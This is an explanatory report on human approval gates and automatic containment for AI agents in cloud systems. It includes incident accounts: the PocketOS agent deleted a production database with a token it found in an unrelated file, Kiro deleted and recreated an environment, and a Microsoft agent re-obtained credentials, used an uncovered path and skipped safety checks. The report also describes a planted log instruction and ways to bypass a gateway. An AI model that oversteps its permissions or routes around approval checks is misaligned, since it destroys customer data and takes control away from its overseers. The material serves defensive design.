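# Human approval and automatic containment for AI agents in production cloud systems

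## What approval gates and automatic containment do

An approval gate is a control that holds an action until a person, or a program standing in for one, allows it. In automatic containment, a program cuts off an identity, a session or a machine without asking anyone first. Both controls matter for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by issuing commands and calls to other software. These agents now work in production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. With enough access, an agent can repair a fault there in the middle of the night or delete the customer database. Which control fits a given case depends on how a cloud account works, and especially on what happens in the account while a person's approval is pending.

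### Identities, credentials and calls

A company that rents computing from a cloud provider receives an account, which holds its servers, databases and stored files. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways engineers change what the account holds: program libraries, typed commands, configuration files that describe the desired result, and clicks in a web portal. All four result in calls to the provider's programming interface (API) that read, create, update or destroy a resource. An AI agent that can send those calls can do whatever an engineer with the same permissions can do.

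Permissions belong to identities. Every account at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, starts with a root user, who has full access that the account's ordinary permission policies cannot restrict. Administrators then create users, for particular people or programs, and roles. AWS's *IAM roles* describes a role as an identity that no single person owns. Any person or program on a role's trust list can take it on temporarily, and while they do, its permissions replace their own. Policies list what each user or role may do, on which resources and under what conditions. They therefore also cap the blast radius, meaning everything that one action can damage if it goes wrong.

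A caller proves its identity with a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder act in the account. A thief with a valid credential gets the same permissions as its owner. An access key for a user does not expire, so a stolen one works until somebody disables it. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* explains that temporary credentials are created on request and last from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS rejects any call made with them. Each call must also include a session token that AWS issues with the credentials. A session in a role can last at most twelve hours, or one hour if the caller reached the role through another role, so a stolen session token stops working within that time. AWS strongly recommends temporary credentials, but some software, such as WordPress plugins, cannot use roles and still needs long-lived keys.

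How much one call can do is easiest to see from the deletion of a database. In AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, the reference page for that call, the sample request comes down to three fields once one leaves out the date, version and signature:

`Action=DeleteDBInstance`
`DBInstanceIdentifier=mydatabase`
`SkipFinalSnapshot=true`

The last field stops AWS from saving a final copy. AWS also deletes the automated backups immediately unless the caller asks to keep them. Nobody can cancel the operation once it has begun. Copies that staff made manually survive. AWS publishes sample Go code that skips the final copy and deletes the automated backups, so a program that uses the sample unchanged does both.

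AWS has some safeguards against accidental database deletion, but they are better suited to people than to programs. An engineer who deletes a database in the web portal has to type "delete me" to confirm. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* lists no such step for deletions through the command line or API, the routes that suit an agent best. AWS turns on deletion protection by default for databases that customers create in the portal, but an identity with permission to modify the database can turn it off with one extra call. After an accidental deletion, the customer can contact AWS support, and recovery "might be possible" for up to six days.

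### The agent as operator, responder and suspect

An AI agent can hold three positions in such an account, and the two controls apply to them differently.

An agent acting as an operator creates servers, resizes them and changes settings. Yang and colleagues gave tasks of this kind to four prototype agents. The prototypes ran on models of the GPT-4 generation, so their success rates are only of historical interest, but one task is still instructive. The agents had to change a rented server from the "standard" type to the "spot" type, which requires destroying the server and building a new one from a saved copy, although it looks like editing a setting. Three of the four prototypes had to work through those steps themselves, and they failed at saving the copy. Anyone who reviews an operator's changes therefore has to know that an update can include a deletion.

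An agent acting as a responder investigates an incident and proposes a response. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent does this for outages (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running). In a demonstration published by Microsoft, a web application could not reach its database because the database refused connections from the public network and the application had no private connection to it. The agent offered to open the database to public access, add the application's addresses to the firewall, or build a private connection. It rated opening the database as fast and moderately secure, and recommended it for quick restoration outside production. The human operator chose that option for its speed. During an attack, a responder agent proposes defensive steps instead, such as blocking an address, disabling an account or isolating a server.

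An agent is a suspect when its own session shows signs of an attack. Someone may have stolen its credential or planted instructions in text it read, or the agent may have gone beyond its task without outside interference. Investigators will want to know the cause, but it makes little difference in the first minutes, because in each case harmful calls will continue under the agent's identity until a person or an automated system stops the session. An agent trusted to respond to attacks can become a suspect within an hour, so a company that uses agents to defend its systems also needs a way to stop them.

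### Both controls in existing products

Azure SRE Agent has an approval gate that Microsoft calls Review mode. The agent investigates, finds a fix and waits for a person to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it carries out the fix immediately and reports what it did. Review mode is the default, and Microsoft recommends it for production systems. The buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so the gate does not cover other actions. Even with approval, the agent needs permission to access the resource. Microsoft blocks the agent's delete operations entirely, so people must perform them in the portal.

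*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) places approval gates, along with isolation and permissions, in the "harness", the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools. A gate there can hold a call regardless of the reasoning that led the model to make it, but only if the call passes through the gate. If the agent can read an access key, it may be able to write a script that sends the request to the cloud provider by another route, bypassing the gate.

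Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security products, is an example of automatic containment. According to Microsoft, when it identifies an attack it can disable a user account, or temporarily contain a suspicious identity so that an intruder cannot use it to move between machines. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that the system logs each action, and that staff can enable the account or release the device once they have finished investigating. These measures apply to ordinary user accounts and devices. Extending them to AI agents may take little technical work, since a cloud provider checks an agent's credential much as it checks a person's, but many automated jobs may depend on one agent's identity, and disabling it would stop them all.

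An observed event, called the trigger, starts automatic containment. People still make a decision, but they make it in advance through pre-authorization, which permits a defined response to a defined event.

### What happens while nobody has answered

The case for treating proposed changes and attacks in progress differently is that waiting for a human's answer leaves a change undone but lets an attack continue. Suppose an agent requests permission at 03:00 to delete a database, and the engineer on call answers at 03:40. Nothing happens to the database in the meantime. Now suppose someone copies an access key to a server outside the company at 03:00, and a security program requests the same engineer's permission to disable the key. If the engineer again answers at 03:40, the thief has had forty minutes to use it.

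Credential exfiltration and active escalation both clearly belong on the attack side. Credential exfiltration is the copying of a credential to a place outside its owner's control. The copying may take less than a second, and no containment will be quick enough to stop it once it has started, but disabling the credential makes the copy useless. Active escalation means that an identity is still gaining permissions beyond those it was given. Delay does further harm here because every new permission widens what the next call can do. The expiry of a temporary credential also gives less protection than it seems to, because an intruder whose session has permission to create users can make a new one, with a key that does not expire, before the session runs out.

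The contrast is less sharp than the engineer example suggests, because waiting to approve a proposed change can also cause harm. In Microsoft's demonstration, the application could not reach its database until somebody approved a repair. With a real service, customers would have been waiting too. An approval gate is therefore safe by default only where the system can tolerate staying as it is. Containment is also a change to production, and if a program disables an identity that a payment service uses, payments stop.

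So the argument for containing first depends not only on urgency but also on a mistaken containment being easier to put right than a mistaken delay. This is often plausible, since staff can re-enable an account but cannot call back data that a thief has copied. However, some containment steps are also hard to undo. Deleting a compromised server may destroy the only copy of something, and it would be odd to exempt that step from approval merely because its purpose is defensive.

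### Levels of automation

The choice between asking first and telling afterwards is much older than cloud computing. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles, and set out a scale of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated it in the form that later writers mostly use. In paraphrase it runs:

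| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
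| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Levels 5, 6 and 7 matter here, and they differ in what happens if nobody answers a message. At level 5, the approval gate, the action does not happen. Microsoft's Review mode is an example. Level 6 gives the person a veto window, a set time in which to stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. At level 7 the action has already happened when the message arrives, as when automatic containment is followed by notification of the responsible people. The duty to inform separates level 7 from level 8, and people need the information to correct a mistake.

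Parasuraman and colleagues divide the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation, rather than assigning one level to the whole system. The functions are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An agent in Review mode gathers and analyses information largely unsupervised, and stops for a person only before it carries out the fix. In automatic containment, a program detects the problem and carries out a response that people chose in advance. "A human in the loop" is therefore an incomplete description of either control unless one knows which of the four functions involves the person.

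### Three measures of error

Both controls make mistakes in two directions. They can let something dangerous through, and they can stop something harmless. Suppose that a control judges 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The counts are invented:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

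The miss rate (false-negative rate) is the share of dangerous actions or real attacks that a control lets through, here 2 out of 20, or 10%. The false-alarm rate (false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of its blocks or containments that were warranted, here 18 out of 67, or about 27%. For an approval gate, a block means a refusal, so an action that waits for an answer and then goes ahead does not count.

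A false-alarm rate of 5% can thus go together with a control that is wrong in nearly three out of four of its blocks. The reason is that harmless actions are so much more numerous. If *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

With *p* at 2%, this gives the 27% precision shown in the table. If only one action in a thousand is dangerous, with *m* and *f* unchanged, precision falls below 2%. Attacks are rare compared with ordinary calls in most cloud accounts, so most automatic containments will be unwarranted unless the trigger has a very low false-alarm rate.

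The same error also has different consequences under the two controls. When a gate wrongly refuses a harmless change, it delays work. When containment wrongly fires, it stops a functioning identity and whatever depends on it. If a gate misses a dangerous action, the action runs with an approval on record. If containment misses an attack, the attack continues until a person finds it by other means. How often people and programs make these errors in practice has to be measured, because the definitions don't determine it.

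Under the rule this report examines, a person must confirm an AI agent's high-risk actions before they run. A program immediately contains credential exfiltration and active escalation, then informs the people responsible.

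## Deciding which actions must wait for a person

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

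The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) on Railway, the cloud platform that hosted PocketOS. It needed an API token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it gave access to the entire Railway account. The agent then deleted the production volume with a single call. According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same call deleted them too, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

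The agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, which is not wholly reliable. But the main facts don't depend on the agent's explanation. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the API ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it.

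### What PocketOS recovered and what Railway changed

Crane published his account about thirty hours after the deletion. By then PocketOS was running again from the three-month-old backup, and he had spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his message and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back.

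Other reports say some data was permanently lost. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) treats the loss of the latest three months as permanent. Techzine also reports an incomplete recovery, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, records "significant data loss". All three match Crane's first post, so they probably describe the situation before the recovery. PocketOS most likely got its data back after about three days, but the claim that nothing is missing depends on Railway's own account.

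PocketOS could not have counted on this. On 13 April another Railway customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API call and asked whether Railway had any backup of its own (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer sets up backups, but the employee did not mention them in the reply.

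Before the incident, customers who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, extends the same grace period to deletions through the API. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer what each token can do. In August, Railway (2026) added a way to restore storage buckets that are awaiting deletion. The first item on Crane's list of demands was a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, but Railway still does not ask anyone to confirm before an API call deletes a volume.

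### Four tests

The PocketOS case suggests four tests for whether an agent's action should wait for approval.

*Can anyone undo it?* An action's name doesn't reliably show whether it can be undone. Until late April, Railway customers could undo the deletion of a volume if they deleted it in the dashboard, but not if they deleted it through the API. The assessment must therefore be based on the method the agent will use, and preferably on a recovery procedure that staff have tried. Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data, but this would not have counted as a way to undo the deletion because nobody at PocketOS knew beforehand that it was possible.

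*How large is the blast radius?* The blast radius is everything the action could affect with the credential behind it, whatever the agent intends. If the agent's explanation is right, it believed it was deleting part of a test system and would have rated the action as low-risk. The blast radius also includes people who depend on the system without knowing it exists, such as the drivers who arrived on the Saturday to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

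*Did anyone ask for it?* Crane wanted work done in staging, and nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The test can't apply to every step, because agents are useful largely for working out intermediate steps themselves, and engineers don't want a message each time an agent opens a log. It matters when a step would destroy, expose or interrupt something. The request must also come from someone entitled to make it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for controlling agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across a group of machines. In one of the paper's attacks, the attacker plants a line in a log instructing any agent that reads it to shut down the checkout service. An agent that complied would be following an instruction from someone with no authority over the service.

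*Would anyone notice an error in time?* The chance to undo something usually expires. If *W* is how long it lasts, *n* the time until somebody notices and *r* the time needed to reverse the action, recovery requires

*n* + *r* ≤ *W*.

Crane had noticed the deletion and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a window of even a few hours would probably have been enough, but *W* was zero for deletions made through the API. A long window can also fail. A 48-hour window that opens on a Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon. Car rental firms work on Saturdays and would report the loss in time, but an office might not miss its payroll database until Monday.

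An action should wait for a person's approval if a mistake could become permanent, either because nobody can undo it or because nobody would notice it soon enough. It should also wait if even a temporary mistake would interrupt work well beyond the task. A request can itself count as approval if it names the exact action and target and comes from a person entitled to make it. Without such a request, a destructive action should wait even in a test environment, because the agent may be wrong about which environment it is in. The PocketOS deletion should have waited under all four of these tests.

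### Applying the tests by environment

Podala Narasimha sorts actions into tiers and gives each tier a rule for development, staging and production. The rules below come from the paper, but most of the examples and the reasons in the last column come from applying the four tests.

| Tier and examples | Development | Staging | Production | Main reason for the production rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
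| Observe: read logs, list servers | Runs | Runs | Runs | Nothing changes |
| Propose: draft a configuration change, do a dry run | Runs | Runs | Runs; a person reviews the draft before it takes effect | An error does no harm until somebody accepts it |
| Act: restart a service, resize a server, edit a firewall rule | Runs | Runs, with notification | Waits for approval | Customers feel an error at once, even a reversible one |
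| Destructive: delete a volume, database or service | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Refused | Nobody may be able to undo it |

Under these rules, the PocketOS agent would have needed approval even if it had been right that the volume belonged to staging. This precaution is sensible and adds little work where deletions are rare, but it would be more of a burden in a development system where agents create and delete temporary servers all day. In such a system, a company could exempt resources that the agent created for the current task.

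In the paper's sample policy, an agent that is refused a deletion in production gets an error message with instructions to open a pull request, which is a written change to the system's configuration files that a person reviews and accepts. The deletion can still happen, but somebody has to read the proposal first, and a tired engineer cannot approve it with one click. Microsoft blocks deletions by its Azure agent for a similar reason, though there staff carry out the deletion by hand. That can also go wrong, as when antjanlaban found two volumes attached at the same place and removed the one with the production data. A reviewed proposal would have given a colleague the chance to spot the mistake, so refusing agents' deletions is most useful where people's own deletions also go through review.

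Sorting calls by name alone would put some of them in the wrong tier. Scaling a service changes how many copies of it run. This is routine unless the requested number is zero, which turns the service off. Podala Narasimha's policy therefore checks the number as well as the command, and refuses zero outright. The change to a spot server in Yang and colleagues' tests poses the same problem because it includes a deletion. Reading can also lead to harm, as it did with the PocketOS agent, which could delete things only after it had read the file containing the token. Podala Narasimha addresses this risk by excluding stored secrets from the agents' read access.

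For some repairs, the table is stricter than the four tests require. When a service runs in several copies, restarting them one at a time affects few customers, a failed restart shows up quickly on the monitoring screens, and a restart is often what staff want from a repair agent. The paper still requires approval in production, though it concedes that approvals cause delay and approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests. One good reason for caution is that an agent may repeat a restart that doesn't help. In another of the paper's examples, an agent makes an incident worse by repeatedly restarting a service whose failures come from a database behind it. A company could reasonably allow the first restart without approval and require approval for the second. The paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how much harm the stricter rule prevents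 or how much delay it causes.

### Why drastic defensive steps also wait

Automatic containment suits narrow steps such as disabling one credential, but some other responses to an attack are major production changes.

Suppose a security program detects suspicious queries to a production database and proposes to disconnect the database from the network. Everybody would notice the disconnection and staff could reverse it, but meanwhile every service that uses the database would stop, including those for customers whom the attack does not affect. If the attacker wanted an outage, disconnecting the database would cause one, and anyone able to imitate the suspicious queries could cause another. If the queries all come from one credential, disabling it stops them and leaves the database running. Disconnecting the database can then wait for an engineer to check whether the intruder has another way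 in.

The same problem is harder to see when many services share a role. If forty services use one role and an attacker has broken into only one of them, revoking the role stops all forty. Restoring service may take longer than revoking the role, because some services will need a restart and staff will have to find and repair jobs that failed halfway. An engineer who knows which services use the role may prefer to move the essential ones to another role before revoking this one.

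Deleting a compromised machine fails the first test. Its disk and memory may hold the only record of how the intruder got in and what they took, which investigators need to work out which other credentials to replace. Deleting the machine immediately also has little benefit, because cutting it off from the network stops the intruder from using it just as well and preserves the evidence. In almost any attack, deletion could probably wait until a person had reviewed the situation.

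Waiting for a person is hardest to justify when an intruder is copying a database by a route that nobody has identified. Isolating the database may then be the only way to stop the theft, and during a forty-minute delay the intruder could copy all of the company's customer records. Pre-authorization lets a company decide, for each database, whether isolation must wait for approval. The company might let a program isolate an internal reporting database on its own, since an outage there causes only inconvenience, but require a call to an engineer for the database that handles payments. A later section covers which events are reliable enough to trigger automatic isolation.

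### Would better safeguards have made approval unnecessary?

A critic of approval gates could argue that PocketOS did not need one, because a narrower credential, a delay on deletion or a separate backup would have saved the company's data without anyone having to answer a prompt.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower credential was available. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab lists tokens that reach only one workspace, one project or one environment, but concedes that the token creation screen did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would presumably not have worked on the production volume. Crane's complaint still has some merit, because Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token that can only change domains.

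Delayed deletion would almost certainly have worked, because Crane raised the alarm so quickly. PocketOS would have been offline until somebody cancelled the deletion, which is much better than three days without recent data. A separate daily backup would have helped less, since up to a day of bookings could have been missing, but customers could have rebuilt one day far more easily than three months.

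The critic is right about this case. Unlike an approval prompt, these safeguards work when people are asleep or careless, and they would have protected antjanlaban too. A prompt might not have saved PocketOS. If the agent believed that the volume belonged to staging, it would probably have said so in its request, and a busy engineer could have approved the deletion without checking. To prevent that, the gate would have had to show the volume's true environment from Railway's records.

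Railway's customers have since run into some of the limits of these safeguards. In *Volume data loss*, a customer found the tables of a live database empty. The delay on deleting volumes didn't help because the volume was healthy, and the customer had never set up backups. Railway's automated reply suggested that the data had disappeared inside the database. In August 2026, Railway's instructions for its database backups still warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and recommended separate exports for that case. The grace period also helps only if somebody knows how to use it. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer tried to recover data by reattaching a deleted volume, which does not work. The volume must be restored through a link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators, who have 48 hours to use it.

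Backups may also be incomplete. Antipov (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data (*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, "'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how an AI reported its mistake").

### The Kiro outage

Safeguards for data also do little about outages, which can be the main harm when nobody loses anything permanently. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The press and Amazon give different accounts of the cause.

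The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the Financial Times's account of the incident. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and the engineer did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another tool called Amazon Q Developer.

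Amazon attributes the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same error could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It describes the event as extremely limited, says no customers enquired about it, and denies that a second event affected AWS. Its spokesperson told reporters that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, and that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts.

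The two accounts may both be right, since the outage could have required both a role with too much access and an agent that chose a drastic repair. Neither account explains how the deletion got past Kiro's default request for authorization. The engineer may have turned that request off or approved the deletion. If the engineer approved it, the confirmation came from the person who had set the task and wanted it finished. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which involves a second person.

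For the most dangerous actions, the approval requirement should apply whether a person or an agent sends the call. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the company's statement that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. An approval requirement limited to the agent's own calls would not have stopped the change, because the engineer made it. In the PocketOS case, the agent used a token that belonged to a person. Podala Narasimha's sample policy would not cover an agent using an engineer's token, because it applies only to requests from the agents' own identities.

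Engineers may resent waiting for a colleague's approval, and Amazon seems wary of that. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, again relaying the Financial Times, says that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. But Amazon told Roytburg's magazine, Fortune, that it had introduced no new approval requirements.

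### What still needs a person

Once a company has narrow credentials, delayed deletion and separate backups, and has practised restoring from those backups, it can drop many of its approval prompts. An agent can delete an unused volume without waiting if anyone can restore it within two days and somebody reads the deletion notice. Four kinds of action should still wait for a person.

- **Disclosure.** Opening a database to the public network, as the operator did in Microsoft's demonstration, lets strangers copy it, and closing it again does not retrieve the copies. The same goes for sending a message to every customer.
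- **Changes to the safeguards.** An agent that turns off deletion protection, shortens the grace period or removes the last separate backup makes later mistakes permanent. Each of these steps looks minor when it happens and may go unnoticed for months.
- **Bulk changes to production data.** Suppose an agent miscalculates the prices in a million records, and customers place orders for a week before anyone notices. Restoring last week's backup would correct the prices and erase the orders.
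- **Interruptions that reach many customers.** Replacing a production environment belongs here, and so do isolating a shared database and revoking a shared role. All the data may survive while customers go without the service for 13 hours.

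## Building the gate and choosing what happens while it waits

Suppose an agent clearing out unused identities in a company's cloud account asks to delete a role called `invoice-export-prod`. Requests like this are hard for a gate to handle. If the agent is wrong, every program that relies on the role stops working, and staff can rebuild the role only if they know which policies and trusted callers it had. Podala Narasimha's rules would refuse the deletion, as would the operations agents that Microsoft and AWS sell. A company that would rather have a person decide needs a gate that gives that person the right facts and lets through exactly what they approved.

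### From proposal to execution

The request first reaches a gateway, a program that stands between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks it against the company's policies, which can let it run, refuse it or hold it for a person. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, write the result of such a check as

Eval(*q*, Π) = (*d*, Γ),

where *q* is the request, Π the set of policies, *d* the decision and Γ the obligations that come with it. Approval by a person can be one of those obligations, so a policy can allow an action on condition that somebody confirms it.

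In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway suspends such a call and shows the reviewer who requested it, the reason, the exact arguments and the result of a dry run, which works out what the call would change without changing it. For the role, the screen might look like this:

| Field | What the reviewer sees | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Cleanup agent, on a task set by a platform engineer | The gateway's own check of both identities |
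| Reason | "No use in the last 90 days" | The agent |
| Exact call | `DeleteRole`, `RoleName=invoice-export-prod` | The suspended call |
| Dry-run result | One quarterly job uses the role; it last ran 91 days ago and runs again tomorrow | Read-only calls made by the gateway |

The agent's reason is true, but deleting the role would still break tomorrow's invoices. The reviewer can see this only because the gateway looked up the job independently. If the agent had written the whole summary, it would probably have left the job out, since it had already concluded that nobody used the role.

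When the reviewer approves, the gateway stores a hash of the tool and its arguments. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text almost certainly changes it. Before releasing the call, the gateway computes the hash again. If *c* is the call that the reviewer saw, *c*′ the call about to run, *t* the current time and *e* the expiry time, the call runs only if

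H(*c*′) = H(*c*) and *t* ≤ *e*.

The agent therefore cannot get approval to delete one role and then delete another, or save an approval to use next week. The gateway should also cancel each approval after one use.

A hash fixes the text of a call but not its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which clears out and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes old build files, but in another, with different build instructions, it deletes the source code and its history. If someone edits those instructions after the approval, the effect changes but the hash stays the same. The hash should therefore also cover any script the call runs. A role has no script, but another service may start using it while the request is pending. To catch this, the gateway can repeat the dry run just before it releases the call and go back to the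 reviewer if the result has changed.

### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

Microsoft describes an early test in which its Azure agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, worked out the login procedure, prompted a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for later use. No attacker was involved. The agent could read the disk that held the software meant to control its credentials, and the researcher gave the agent new authority without seeing anything that looked like an approval request.

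Microsoft has since moved the controls to a small virtual machine and a proxy outside it. Code that the agent writes runs in its own virtual machine, which by default cannot reach the internet. Tools inside the machine get a placeholder instead of a credential. When a tool sends a request, the proxy checks it and swaps the placeholder for a real, short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. With this design, the agent would never hold a credential that could delete the role. The proxy would supply one only after the approval, and only for that deletion.

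Podala Narasimha adds a check at the server that controls the Kubernetes cluster. The agent's machines have no network route to that server, which also applies its own rules to agents' identities, so a call that bypasses the gateway is still subject to them.

In *Beyond Autonomy*, Pan and Hou (2026) describe a gateway in a commercial platform for managing retail chains and claim that its design makes it impossible to bypass. Microsoft's experience suggests that companies should test such claims. Its agent once shut down a virtual machine through a path the approval policy did not cover, and its engineers more recently found that an action blocked in one tool was still possible through another.

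### Who may approve

An agent should not approve its own request. On Pan and Hou's platform, one process proposes a change, another reviews it with a separate model call and more conservative instructions, and the gateway carries it out. The gateway also holds calls it scores as medium or high risk until a person confirms them. Tasks rated simple skip the reviewing model. Pan and Hou report a 0.5% rate of "unreviewed risk execution errors" on their own platform, so some risky actions evidently ran without review, perhaps because they were scored too low.

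The same principle applies to people, so the engineer who set the agent's task should not approve its requests. For `invoice-export-prod`, the reviewer should come from the team that runs the invoice job, because they would know what tomorrow's run is for.

A second approver usually reads the same screen as the first, so the same misleading information can fool both. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous requests, and half of those misses come from a misleading dry run that would fool anyone. The pair still misses slightly more than 5%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Requiring a second approver also makes answers slower. If each independently has a 90% chance of answering before the deadline, the share of requests that expire rises from 10% to 19%. These rates are invented, but the trade-off is general. A second approver is probably worthwhile for an action that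 nobody can undo, such as removing the last backup, but not for restarting a service. The second approver is most useful if they check a different source, such as the job schedule, before looking at the agent's request.

### Keeping a pending request alive

The gateway may restart while a request is waiting for approval. If it held the request only in memory, the request is lost, and the agent either waits indefinitely or submits it again. Pan and Hou avoid this by saving the task in a pending state. After a restart, the system rebuilds the task from the saved record alone, so the task cannot resume as though somebody had approved it.

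The gateway can also crash after it has sent an approved call but before it has recorded the reply. It then has no record of whether the call ran. Pan and Hou's gateway gives each call an identifier, called an idempotency key, and rejects a second call with the same key. Without this check, repeating the role deletion would hardly matter, since the second deletion would fail, but repeating an order for twenty servers would leave the company with forty.

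The reviewer's answer must also reach the right request. AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the reference page for answers to its DevOps Agent, lists separate identifiers for the approval request, for the paused tool call and for resuming the agent's run. Without these identifiers, an engineer with five pending requests might release the wrong one.

### When nobody answers

A gate needs one deadline for the reviewer's answer and another for using the approval. The approval can expire within minutes, because the gateway can send the call as soon as the reviewer agrees. The deadline for the answer is harder to choose, because the company must also decide what happens if the reviewer misses it.

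If nobody answers the request to delete the role, the gate should refuse it. An unused role does little harm overnight, and the agent can ask again in working hours with a new dry run. The refusal should include the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by other means. The agent could otherwise remove the role's policies one at a time, leaving the role in place but useless, so the gateway should also hold any other change to that role. It should also limit resubmissions, because the agent may otherwise repeat an unanswered request many times overnight.

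Holding the request open suits routine work that somebody wants done, such as resizing a server before a busy month. An engineer who reviews the queue on Monday may rely on information from Friday, so the gateway should repeat the dry run when the engineer opens the request. An agent in the middle of a change should not wait with its request open, because it would leave the system half changed over the weekend.

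When a repair is waiting for approval, the gateway should escalate by ringing a second engineer and then a manager, because a refusal at 03:30 prolongs the outage. Everyone on that list needs the authority to approve the repair. In Azure SRE Agent, according to Microsoft, only people with the agent's administrator role have that authority.

The gateway could also run the action unless someone vetoes it before the deadline. That would be reckless for the role, since no reply at night probably means people are asleep. It may be reasonable for restarting one copy of a failing service, where delay does more harm than a mistaken restart.

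### One command or a whole plan

To delete the role safely, the agent would create a new role for the invoice job, switch the job to it, check that the job runs, and only then delete the old role. The gate can require approval for each of these calls or for the whole plan. According to Microsoft, approving every step leaves the agent no autonomy, while approving only the plan leaves everything after that approval unchecked.

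When the gate requires approval for each call, the reviewer sees the exact arguments and current results but may not see where the steps lead. A request to create a role, for example, looks harmless regardless of what the agent does next. The work also stops partway whenever nobody responds, and an engineer who gets four requests in ten minutes will probably read the last one least carefully, even if it is for a deletion.

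With a plan, the reviewer sees the aim and the order of the steps, and decides once. But agents change their plans. If the invoice job fails under the new role, the agent may give that role more permissions, which nobody approved. Conditions in a plan can also go unmet. In the incident with the virtual machine, Microsoft had told the agent to complete five safety checks before shutting a machine down. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the case resembled an earlier one in its memory. A reviewer who had approved the plan would have relied on checks that never took place. The gateway therefore has to verify any condition that an approval depends on.

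A company can combine the two by approving the plan as a list of exact calls, each with its own hash. Calls on the list run without further approval, except the deletion, which needs a second approval just before it runs because it is the hardest step to reverse. Any other change goes back to the reviewer. This works less well when an argument, such as a new server's identifier, does not exist until an earlier step has run. The plan then has to state a rule for the argument, for example that the server must be one the agent created for this task.

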